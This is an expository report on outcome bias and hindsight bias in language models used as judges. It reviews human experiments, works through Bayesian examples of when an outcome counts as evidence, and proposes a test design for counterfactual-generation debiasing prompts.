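# Do counterfactual-generation prompts debias language models acting as judges?

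## Outcome bias, hindsight bias and models that judge

Outcome bias is rating a decision better or worse because of how it turned out, when the result reveals nothing more about the quality of the decision. Hindsight bias is overstating, after learning a result, how likely it looked beforehand. Psychologists have documented both in people for decades. Language models may have the same biases when developers use them as graders, because a grader often sees the outcome before giving a mark. Research on people suggests that it may help to have the judge think of other ways things could have gone before deciding. An instruction to do this is called a counterfactual-generation prompt, and it is easy to try with a language model. This report examines whether such prompts make language models fairer judges.

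### Judge models

A judge model is a language model used to score, rank or give a verdict on a piece of work or a decision. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two usual formats. In scoring, the model receives an instruction, a question and one response, and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses and returns a preference.

The scoring prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requires the model to rate a response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to give a single integer with no explanation. The pairwise version allows A, B or a tie, along with a confidence rating. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 10 and requires step-by-step reasoning before the score. This difference matters for counterfactual generation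 because a judge limited to a single integer cannot write down alternatives in its answer.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a division of these judges' uses into measuring how well a system performs, improving a model by using the judge's scores or comments in its training, and building datasets. Pairwise judging is common in collecting preferences, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback among the applications of pairwise judging. Single-item scoring suits rubric marking and educational feedback. The judges in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, mark one student's mathematics solution against a reference answer. A judge's bias can therefore affect a student's mark or, through training, another model's behaviour.

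Ye and colleagues test for such biases by changing one thing that should not matter, running the judge again and checking whether the verdict stays the same. The twelve biases they cover include a preference for longer answers and for answers with an invented citation, but not outcome bias or hindsight bias. The closest is "fallacy oversight", where the judge overlooks faulty reasoning because the final answer is right.

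Repeating the test on the same judge would not reveal an outcome bias, because the bias is a systematic error. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow from measurement theory the distinction between random error, which makes results vary between runs, and systematic error, which can be the same in every run. Developers usually validate judge models by their agreement with human graders, but that check also fails if humans share the bias, and the next experiments show that they do.

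### Two experiments on people

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates fifteen short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate, and the man either recovers or dies, depending on the version.

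The physician knew the same things in both versions, and the reader's information differed only in the last line. The mean rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the successes were rated 0.70 higher on average. Students rated the success higher in 44.3% of the individual comparisons, the failure higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest.

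Baron and Hershey don't count it as a bias when a judge who knows less than the decision maker did treats a bad result as a hint that something was wrong with the decision, since that can be reasonable. To rule this out, they state the probabilities and tell their readers that nothing relevant is missing. Readers may still doubt the 8%, or imagine that a real doctor would have known more. A later experiment in the same paper addresses much of this problem by using bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man gives up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, readers rated that choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

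Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still gave significantly higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight said they had not taken outcomes into account, though all four had.

Hindsight bias affects a probability estimate, whereas outcome bias affects a grade. In the founding experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff had students read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains; the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students then divided 100% probability among four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.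 One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different ending as the true one, so three of those groups received a false report.

Readers who were not told an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while readers who were told the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six runs with four different stories. In every one, readers who were told an ending rated it more likely than readers who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. In a run with Hebrew-speaking students, the line about the officers learning caution scored 5.78 out of 7 for relevance among readers who believed the British had won, 4.28 among readers with no ending, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

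Fischhoff concedes that a rise of this kind does not by itself prove an error, since someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned something true about mountain warfare. In his second experiment, he therefore asked readers who had been given an ending to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". Anything they had learned from the ending could not justify a higher estimate, because the question was about what they would have said without it. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points too high on average, and the difference from the original 10.8 was not statistically significant.

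The Gurkha story showed almost no hindsight effect in this second experiment. Readers whom Fischhoff had told of a British victory reconstructed a probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% among those who did not know the outcome. He attributes the weak effect to sampling error. Later replications have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's public atlas of replications lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), is a preregistered Brazilian study of 431 people that found no significant difference and, after pooling all its comparisons, only a small effect. So it would be unwise to expect a large hindsight effect from every short historical passage, whether the reader is a person or a model.

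### One bias without the other

In the bypass case, a reader might learn that the man died, agree that the risk beforehand was 8%, and still mark the physician down. That reader shows outcome bias but not hindsight bias, because their estimate of the risk has not changed.

The reverse combination is also possible, and Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) found something close to it in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, a study of 191 Dutch doctors. Most were emergency physicians, and the rest were mainly general practitioners. They read four emergency cases, each randomly given a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. For each case, they said whether the care was adequate and estimated the probability of a bad outcome. In a headache case with excellent care, the ending made no significant difference to either answer. The results for the other three cases were as follows.

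| Case | Measure | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Doctors who rated care adequate | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Abdominal pain | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 20.0% | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Trauma | Doctors who rated care adequate | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Trauma | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 31.5% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain | Doctors who rated care adequate | 24% | 8% | 5% |
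| Chest pain | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 38.2% | 49.2% | 62.2% |

In the chest-pain case, reporting a bad outcome raised the estimated risk by 13 points compared with reporting no outcome, but barely changed the share of doctors who approved of the care. Part of the reason is surely that the care was poor, so approval was already too low to fall much. Even so, a remedy that corrects a judge's probabilities may not correct its grades, so testing its effect on one does not establish its effect on the other.

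### How to measure them

Each bias has its own measure. For outcome bias it is the score gap:

Score gap = mean score with the good outcome − mean score with the bad outcome, for the same item

For the physician's bypass decision, the gap is 0.85 − (−0.05) = 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. An unbiased judge has a gap of zero if the outcome gives no further evidence about the decision.

For hindsight bias it is the hindsight shift:

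Hindsight shift = probability after disclosure, when the question asks for the earlier view − probability in the foresight condition

In the foresight condition, the judge does not learn the outcome. For one of Fischhoff's other stories, about a near-riot in Atlanta, readers in this condition gave the actual outcome a probability of 11.3%. Readers who knew the outcome but tried to answer as if they did not gave it 24.6%, a shift of 13.3 points. Asking them to answer as if they did not know is essential, because otherwise the measure mixes bias with whatever the judge has legitimately learned from the outcome.

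A foresight condition is also useful for the score gap, although the formula does not require one. Without it, a study cannot show whether a judge is harsh on failures or generous to successes. In the abdominal-pain case, doctors' approval was 44 percentage points higher with the good ending than with the bad one. The middle column shows that the bad ending lowered approval by 40 points and the good ending raised it by only 4. In the chest-pain case, nearly all of the difference came from the good ending.

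In a side-by-side design, each participant or model call sees both outcomes, while in a separate-groups design each sees only one. Baron and Hershey's first experiment was side by side. The matching cases were far apart in the questionnaire, but many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which shrinks the gap between ratings of good and bad outcomes. A side-by-side design could also widen the gap, because two cases identical except for the ending may suggest to the reader that the ending is supposed to count. Baron and Hershey therefore ran a separate-groups experiment with 111 students in Baron's own class on thinking and decision-making. The students were more willing to let a fellow student choose gambles for them after that student had won, and less willing after a loss, even in a version where the loser had made the more sensible sequence of choices.

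Cohen's d allows comparison between studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, using separate groups for success and failure. When the physician made the decision, the mean rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. The difference was 1.36 and the pooled standard deviation was about 1.25, which gives a d of 1.10. When the patient decided, d was 0.77. In the original study, where the same people judged both outcomes side by side, d was 0.53 for the physician's decision and 0.21 for the patient's.

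The separate-groups design probably explains some of that increase, but the two versions of d also use different standard deviations, and the participants were different kinds of people with different views. Only 44 of the online participants said that outcomes should not count, whereas nearly all of the students Baron and Hershey asked had said so. Those 44 still showed a d of 0.64. The separate-groups design is easy to use with a judge model, because a new call includes nothing from the previous one unless someone puts it in the prompt.

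### Experts grading trainees

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) tested 62 supervisors of general-practice trainees in Rotterdam. Unlike undergraduates rating surgeons, these supervisors evaluate trainees as part of their job, and they had done so for nearly eight years on average. Each read six cases in which a trainee settles on one of two plausible diagnoses without considering or testing for the other. In one case, the trainee treats breathlessness as pneumonia and never checks for a clot in the lung. The patient recovers on antibiotics in one version and gets worse because of a clot in the other. Every supervisor read three cases with good outcomes and three with bad outcomes, and never saw both versions of the same case.

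The supervisors scored the trainees on the Dutch school scale of 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass. They gave identical reasoning an average of 6.26 after a favourable outcome and 5.25 after an adverse one, which is the difference between a pass and a fail.

The supervisors also wrote feedback and then scored the trainee again. The second scores were no different, so ordinary, undirected reflection did not help. In the feedback, 97% of the points concerned the process of diagnosis. The bad ending produced more criticism (2.35 negative points per case against 1.80), but nearly all of it was about the trainee's steps rather than the result. Someone reading that feedback would find little sign that the ending had influenced the score. Likewise, a judge model's rationale that never mentions the outcome is weak evidence that the outcome had no effect. The way to find out is to swap the ending and compare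 the scores.

### The remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to shrink these gaps, and it is easy to run them together. van Sassen and colleagues write that cautioning reviewers has proven ineffective, and that hiding the outcome until after the feedback is not feasible in daily practice. (A developer who controls a judge's prompt can often just delete the line.) Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, report that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias in people. The remedies differ in what the judge knows and when:

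- A warning tells the judge that the bias exists and asks for care.
- An ignore instruction leaves the outcome in view and tells the judge to set it aside, as in Fischhoff's second experiment.
- Estimating before disclosure makes the judge commit to a probability or a score first, and reveals the outcome afterwards.
- Generating alternatives makes the judge produce other outcomes that could have followed, or reasons for them, before giving a verdict.
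- Seeing both outcomes puts the good and the bad ending of the same case in front of one judge, who can then notice that the decision is identical.
- Blinding withholds the outcome altogether, so that the judge has nothing to ignore.

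## When an outcome is evidence about the thing judged

Each of these remedies weakens the outcome's effect on the verdict, which improves the verdict only if the outcome was having too much effect. If a patient dies from an operation whose risk everyone had correctly put at 8%, the death is no reason to mark the physician down. But if a program fails a test, a judge who disregards the failure will give the program too high a mark.

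### The argument for ignoring outcomes

The case for disregarding outcomes altogether has four premises:

1. The judge's task is to rate the quality of a decision.
2. That quality depends only on what the decision maker knew or could have found out, and on what they wanted to achieve.
3. The outcome came later, so it is not one of those things.
4. A judge should take account only of the things on which quality depends.

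It follows that the outcome should never change the rating.

Baron and Hershey accept the first three premises and point out that only a clairvoyant could use an outcome to make a better decision. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models that make decisions, such as how to sort insurance claims. He argues that an answer key made of realised outcomes "measures the wrong thing", because results depend partly on luck. He would accept such a key only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

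Premise 4 is the weak point because what makes a decision good is different from what helps a judge find out whether it was good. A fingerprint on a gun does not make anyone guilty, for example, but a jury should still hear about it. Baron and Hershey avoid confusing the two by sorting information according to who has it. Only the decision maker has "Actor Information", only the judge has "Judge Information", and both have "Joint Information". The outcome is Judge Information, but it can be a clue to what the decision maker knew, which is especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead the people evaluating them.

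*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) describes an American case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer reported a quick movement, as if for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this, and a search found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges held that the absence of a weapon was irrelevant, since the officer could not have known about it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help a jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin argues that courts should admit this kind of evidence more often than they do.

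So premise 4 needs narrowing. A judge can disregard the outcome if it already has all the information that the quality of the decision depends on and can work out from it how good the decision was, but both conditions are hard to meet.

### Hedden's defence of hindsight

Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that these conditions often fail, and that people who raise their estimates in hindsight are often being rational. Let S be the strength, from 0 to 1, with which the evidence available beforehand supported an event. On one of Hedden's definitions, a person shows hindsight bias if they expect S to be higher once they know that the event happened:

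E(S | event) > E(S)

Hedden thinks a sensible person will often satisfy this inequality, partly because judges rarely have all the evidence. His example is jurors deciding whether a railway should have foreseen a derailment. In the experiment behind the example, participants read expert testimony and an official declaration that the track was hazardous, but a long-serving railway employee would know things that no briefing could convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so learning that a train did derail makes it more likely that the missing evidence pointed towards a derailment.

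His other argument applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because the judge may not know what it supports. Suppose someone is using raw data to work out how likely a chemical is to cause a rare cancer, but can't remember which of two versions of a step in the formula is correct. One version gives a probability of 0.999 and the other gives 0.001. Since they can't tell which is right, they are 50% confident that a given exposed worker will get the cancer. If they then learn that the worker did get it, they should become almost certain that 0.999 was the right answer. Their estimate of the probability that the data supported before the outcome was known should rise from 0.5 to about 0.998.

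Hedden doubts that a perfect reasoner would always be certain what the evidence supports. He borrows a case in which someone constructs a valid proof and then hears that their coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticeable errors in 99% of people. They should doubt the proof even if the drug has not affected them. He also argues that if hindsight bias is irrational only by the standard of a perfect reasoner, it is far less embarrassing than psychologists have supposed, since everyone already knows that people are not perfect reasoners.

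Hedden writes that if the hindsight estimate is often the more accurate one, asking people to think of reasons to expect the opposite "may be a step in the wrong direction". His conclusion bears directly on counterfactual-generation prompts.

### How much of the shift this can excuse

Fischhoff asked some readers to answer as if they did not know the ending. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (Dorst, 2024) shows that this only partly avoids Hedden's problem. People are often unsure what they would have said. If they trust their own judgment at all, they should think they would more likely have leaned towards the truth than away from it. So when they learn the truth, they should raise their estimate of how likely they would have thought it was.

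Dorst proves that a rational person makes this shift exactly when their earlier probability, whatever it was, has a positive covariance with the truth. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) The size of the shift follows from the definition of covariance:

Rational shift = covariance of the earlier probability with the truth ÷ probability of the event

For a well-calibrated person, the covariance is the variance of the earlier probability, which makes the shift easy to calculate. Someone who cannot tell whether they would have said 50% or 70% should shift by only 1.7 percentage points. Fischhoff's readers shifted by 9.2 points on average. The probabilities of the four endings add up to 100%, so a typical starting point is 25%, and a shift of about 9 points is rational for someone equally torn between 10% and 40%. That is a lot of doubt about one's own opinion,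 but it isn't absurd after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war.

Dorst does not conclude that every shift is justified. People may trust their earlier judgment too much, and a shift is unjustified if they know exactly what their earlier probability was, as they would for a fair coin. Hedden also calls his defence partial, because people may shift further than the evidence warrants or for irrelevant reasons, such as protecting their self-esteem.

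In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Gerken (2024) replies that psychologists have not made the mistake Hedden attributes to them. He restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that researchers often recognise these principles, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases.

The history of this research supports much of this reply. Baron and Hershey set out their three kinds of information in 1988. In 1992 they criticised other researchers for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz (*Judgment by Outcomes*, 1995) answered that researchers could study the habit without settling that question. Fischhoff, too, has described his tasks as a way to separate the bias from genuine learning.

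Still, Gerken's reply is stronger for outcome bias than for hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey told judges the odds of the roulette bets, so the judges had no missing evidence to infer and no probability to work out. The Gurkha passage gives no odds, so Hedden's second argument applies to its readers even if they had all the facts the foresight group had.

### Two worked examples

Bayes' rule determines how much an outcome should change a judge's mind. Wittlin illustrates it with 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Three quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Of the 100 bad outcomes, 75 came from bad decisions, so a judge who learns that a decision turned out badly should raise the probability that it was bad from 50% to 75%.

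The next two examples also use made-up numbers, purely as illustrations. Suppose a judge thinks that a surgeon's choice to operate is sound with probability 0.80, and that patients die after 8% of sound choices and 20% of unsound ones. After one death:

P(sound | death) = (0.80 × 0.08) / (0.80 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.064 / 0.104 ≈ 0.62

Now suppose a judge thinks that a piece of code is correct with probability 0.80. A certain test fails for 2% of correct programs, perhaps because the test itself is unreliable, and for 90% of incorrect ones. After one failure:

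P(correct | failure) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.016 / 0.196 ≈ 0.08

The judge starts with the same confidence in both cases. After the death, it should still think the surgeon was probably right, but after the failed test it should have almost no confidence in the code. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how often the bad result follows poor work divided by how often it follows good work. The ratio is 20 to 8, or 2.5, for the death, and 90 to 2, or 45, for the failed test.

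| | Surgeon's choice | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is good, before any result | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After a bad result | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| After a good result | 0.82 | 0.98 |

A rational judge of the surgeon reacts far more to a death than to a recovery because deaths are rarer. So judging failures harshly while giving little credit for successes is not in itself a sign of bias. A judge is consistent only if its probabilities after a death and after a recovery, weighted by how likely each result was, average to its probability before the result was known.

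The Dutch doctors who judged emergency cases come close to passing this check in two of the three cases where the ending mattered, if one treats the share who approved of the care as a rough measure of confidence. In the abdominal-pain case, doctors who saw no ending put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9%. Weighting the approval rates for the good and bad endings by that estimate gives 81%, close to the 84% approval rate among doctors who saw no ending. The corresponding figures are 32% and 31% for trauma, and 15% and 8% for chest pain, a worse match. A biased judge can also pass the check by overreacting to good and bad news in the right proportion. But the results leave open the possibility that some of those large swings were reasonable inferences from short case descriptions.

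### When the file is complete

In the surgeon example, the death counts as evidence because the judge does not know everything about the case. Deaths are more common after unsound choices, such as operating on a patient who is too frail or overlooking a warning sign, so a death makes it more likely that this surgeon made one.

Suppose instead that the file describes the patient's condition in full and correctly gives the risk of death as 8%. The judge may still be unsure whether the choice was sound, because it is debatable whether relief from pain justifies that risk. But the patient had an 8% chance of dying whichever side of the debate is right. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the death changes nothing:

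P(sound | death, full file) = (0.80 × 0.08) / (0.80 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.08) = 0.80

Baron and Hershey make the same point with a pack of cards. Drawing a few cards helps someone estimate how many in the pack are red, but someone who already knows the pack is an ordinary one, and puts each card back, learns nothing. They add that an outcome is no evidence of a decision maker's utilities, meaning how much each possible result mattered to them. Wittlin draws a similar distinction in law. An outcome can help establish the facts the decision maker faced, but once those facts are settled, it has no bearing on whether the decision was reasonable.

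This matters for experiments that swap the ending at random. Randomisation makes the ending unrelated to the quality of the decision, but the judge is not told this. A judge that treats the ending as true and has an incomplete file should be influenced by it.

### Garmess and the intruder

Negligence is harder, because it depends on risks a person should have noticed. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, studied it with a story in which a man called Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, though he knows his family is away. He gets his gun, opens a bedroom door, sees a shadow move and fires. The dead man is a burglar in one version and a friend of the family in another. In an earlier study that used the story, readers rated Garmess's blame at 3.61 out of 10 when he killed the burglar and 5.78 when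 he killed the friend.

Nobes and colleagues' second experiment, with 241 people, used a sharper contrast. Garmess was either armed or unarmed, and either he killed the friend or the burglar escaped unharmed. The researchers also asked how negligent he had been. Blame rose by 0.57 standard deviations with each standard deviation increase in perceived negligence, but by only 0.10 with the same increase in the severity of the outcome. For punishment, the figures were 0.48 and 0.35. So a worse outcome increased blame mostly by making Garmess seem more negligent, though it also increased punishment directly.

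Garmess seems more negligent when the victim was a friend. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, attribute results like this to hindsight bias, which makes the harm look like something the person should have foreseen. Nobes and colleagues suggest instead that people are updating rationally. Most readers assume at first, as Garmess does, that there is a burglar upstairs. They have no reason to question this if the man is a burglar, but if he turns out to be a friend, they realise that Garmess took a serious risk by not calling out first.

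Kneer and Machery anticipate this kind of reply. They point out that law and ethics define negligence by the probability of harm at the time of the act, so a rational change in the probability after the event does not justify changing the verdict. This is a good answer to anyone who confuses the two probabilities, but it does not address Hedden's argument that the outcome can be evidence about the probability at the time of the act.

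The updating account has another difficulty. The person upstairs could have been harmless in either version, and Garmess had the same reasons to consider that. Readers who learn that he shot a burglar overlook this possibility and judge him too leniently, which is an understandable mistake about the facts they were given. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, also point out that the effect is much weaker when people see both endings side by side.

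The two accounts make different predictions about counterfactual-generation prompts. If Nobes and colleagues are right, asking readers to imagine other outcomes should mainly make them harsher towards the lucky Garmess, because it makes them think of the innocent friend. If a death makes people think the earlier risk was higher, the prompt should also make them more lenient towards the unlucky Garmess. The score gap should shrink in either case, so the gap alone cannot show which account is right. Nobes and colleagues propose a test in which people rate negligence before and after they learn the outcome.

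### What counts as an outcome for an essay

A test result reveals a property the code already had, whereas a decision leads to an event that might have gone otherwise. Running the same program again will usually produce the same failure, but the next patient with the same 8% risk will probably survive. A failed test is strong evidence if the judge is rating whether the code works, but weaker evidence if the judge is rating whether the programmer made sensible choices given an ambiguous specification.

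An essay has no obvious equivalent. Several later facts about it could serve as an outcome, and their value as evidence varies:

- **Another marker's grade.** This is informative if the marker is competent. But if a school plans to average the two grades, the second marker should not see the first, since the first marker's opinion would then count twice.
- **Acceptance or rejection by an editor.** Suppose an editor accepts 30% of good essays and 10% of weak ones. A judge who thinks an essay is good with probability 0.80 should lower that to 0.76 after a rejection and raise it to 0.92 after an acceptance. Here the good news deserves the larger reaction, because it is rarer.
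- **A forecast that fails.** If an essay gives an 80% chance of rain and the day is dry, the author may have reasoned perfectly well. Wittlin discusses a weather forecaster in this position and concludes that the dry day can still count for something, unless the judge knows that the weather defied all current understanding.
- **A correct final answer in a mathematics solution.** This is good evidence that the answer is right and much poorer evidence that each step is valid.

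In principle, the judge can see the whole essay, so an outcome can reveal little hidden information. A rejection letter should not change a perfect reader's mark for style or structure. But judges don't read perfectly, so, by Hedden's second argument, an editor's decision can be evidence of a weakness that the judge missed.

The same question arises when people evaluate experiments. In *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs*, Bradon found that information about results influenced ratings of a design more than any other factor. Part of that influence might be reasonable, since a failed experiment can lead a reader to notice a flaw in the design. One cannot tell how much of the effect was bias without knowing how much the readers could have worked out from the design alone.

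### A standard for debiasing prompts

A judge should react to an outcome only to the extent that it is evidence about the thing judged. A debiasing prompt must therefore shrink the score gap when the outcome is uninformative and leave it unchanged when the outcome is informative.

Imagine a prompt with these results on a ten-point scale:

| Kind of outcome | Gap without the prompt | Gap with the prompt | Reduction |
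|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Diagnostic | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The prompt removed 0.5 points of bias, more than a third of the total, so a study that used only uninformative outcomes would report a success. But the prompt also cut the judge's response to real evidence by 1.5 points, or half, so it has probably just made the judge less responsive to outcomes of any kind. Blinding goes further and removes the whole gap in both rows, which makes it ideal for the bypass operation but a poor choice for code.

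Leaving the gap alone makes sense only if the gap on diagnostic items was already the right size, which a tester can check if the error rates are known. Suppose a judge should give 9 to correct code and 4 to incorrect code, and should score uncertain cases between them in proportion to the probability that the code is correct. With the probabilities in the code example, the gap between a pass and a failure should be 5 × (0.975 − 0.082), or about 4.5 points. A judge with a gap of 3.0 would already be giving the test too little weight. The same calculation gives a gap of about 1.0 point for the surgeon with an incomplete file and zero with a complete file.

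### The design of a fair test

The uninformative items can be decisions with stated odds, like Baron and Hershey's. The informative items could be programs with test results. A study could also use the same surgical case twice, once with the full file and once without the notes on the patient's condition, so that the patient's death is uninformative with the full file and informative without the notes.

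The test also needs a control prompt that asks for as much reasoning but no alternatives. It might ask the judge to restate the facts and apply each marking criterion in 200 words, while the counterfactual-generation prompt asks for 200 words on other ways the case could have ended. If both prompts reduce the gap equally, the benefit comes from writing at length before scoring, not from imagining alternatives.

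Each item needs a version with a good ending and a version with a bad one. Suppose a judge gives a decision 8.0 after a success and 6.7 after a failure, and a prompt raises every score by half a point. Researchers who tested only failures would see the score rise to 7.2 and might conclude that the prompt reduced outcome bias, even though the gap between success and failure would still be 1.3.

The test should also include a foresight condition, in which the judge scores the decision without being shown the outcome. A prompt could close the gap between the two scores by making the judge uncertain about everything. If the scores fall to 5.4 and 5.2 but the same judge's foresight score is 7.8, the smaller gap is no improvement. When the outcome is uninformative, a successful prompt should bring both scores close to the foresight score. The tester should also run each prompt in the foresight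 condition, since a prompt may change the scores even when there is no outcome to correct for.

The number of items depends on how much the effect varies between them. For each item, the tester takes the gap under the control prompt and subtracts the gap under the counterfactual-generation prompt. Suppose these reductions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an average reduction of 0.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The required number is:

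n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 71 items

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the reduction to 0.25 points would quadruple the number of items needed, to about 283.

The diagnostic items need more care because a non-significant result does not show that the prompt does no harm. With 71 items, the margin of error on the average reduction is about 0.35 points either way, so even if the measured reduction is zero, the prompt could be removing a third of a point of the evidence's legitimate effect on the score. A tester would need about 142 items of each kind to detect a 0.5-point difference between the reductions on the two kinds.

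With three prompts (none, control and counterfactual) and three versions of each item (good ending, bad ending and no ending), 71 items of each kind require 1,278 calls to the model. Repeating each call and averaging the scores would reduce the random variation in each item's score, but not the real differences between items.

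## People asked to explain how things could have gone otherwise

Psychologists have tested counterfactual generation on people since the 1970s. Most of their trials measure probability estimates or beliefs rather than grades, so they are more directly relevant to hindsight bias than to outcome bias.

### The early trials

In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff gave people short descriptions of scientific studies. Some readers learned the results, while others considered the same results as possibilities. Readers who knew a result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to be confirmed if the study were repeated. Slovic and Fischhoff also asked readers who knew the result to explain how the study could have produced the opposite one, which reduced the hindsight effect but did not eliminate it.

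A result is evidence about what a repeat would find, so the two groups should have differed somewhat. Explaining the opposite result may therefore have removed some legitimate learning along with the bias. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of the paper's first experiment, which supports the existence of the bias but did not test the remedy. Chen and colleagues ran that replication in 2021 with 608 people and found a d of 0.40.

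*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared telling people to consider the opposite with telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. It reported two experiments with 150 participants in all. The first examined how people take in new evidence on social issues, and the second examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than trying to be fair did.

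People told to consider the opposite probably weren't just trying to please the researchers, because an instruction to be unbiased makes the desired answer even more obvious, yet it worked less well. But considering the opposite also gives people more to think about, so the extra thinking might have helped whatever its content. Lord and colleagues also got people to consider the opposite by making the opposite possibility more prominent in the materials, and that worked too. The equivalent for a judge model would be to write the alternatives into the prompt instead of asking the model to produce them.

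Neither experiment involved a known outcome, which limits what we can learn from them about hindsight. In 1988, Arkes and colleagues tested hindsight more directly in a study of neuropsychologists. The participants read about a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Roese and Vohs report that giving reasons reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it.

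The researchers gave the neuropsychologists a list of alternatives and had them defend the correct diagnosis as well as the wrong ones. This was a mild and balanced version of the remedy, so its success may not carry over to an open-ended request for everything that could have happened instead.

Kamin and Rachlinski's 1995 experiment asked prospective jurors to assess the precautions taken against a possible flood, a task closer to grading. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports that jurors who did not know a flood had happened found the precautions largely appropriate, while those who knew found them insufficient. The experiment also tested a judge's instruction meant to counter hindsight bias, but it did not help.

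Professional experience does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. In two studies with 1,729 participants in total, Strohmaier and colleagues found that legal professionals judged a company director's actions more harshly, and thought bankruptcy more foreseeable, when they knew the company had failed. Earlier results were mixed. In one study, judges ignored what a police search had turned up when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds to search.

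### When more alternatives make it worse

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that thinking of many alternatives helped less than thinking of a few. They used Fischhoff's passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas and told students either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had. The students then listed either two or ten thoughts about how the losing side could have won. A control group read the passage without an ending and listed nothing.

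In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who knew the ending estimated the chance that the losing side could have won. In the second, with 79 students, those who knew the ending estimated what chance they would have given the actual winner if nobody had told them the result. The second experiment also had a group who learned the ending but listed no thoughts.

| Group | Experiment 1: chance for the losing side | Experiment 2: chance for the winning side |
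|---|---|---|
| Not told the ending (rated either side) | 55.2% | 48.3% |
| Told the ending, no thoughts | not tested | 58.2% |
| Told the ending, two thoughts | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Told the ending, ten thoughts | 24.1% | 68.0% |

Hindsight bias lowers the figures in the first column and raises those in the second. The second column is the better measure because it comes from a question about what people would have thought beforehand. In that experiment, learning the ending raised the estimate by 9.9 percentage points among students who listed no thoughts and by 19.7 points among students asked for ten. The students asked for ten managed almost nine on average, but they found the task hard, with a median difficulty rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for students asked for two.

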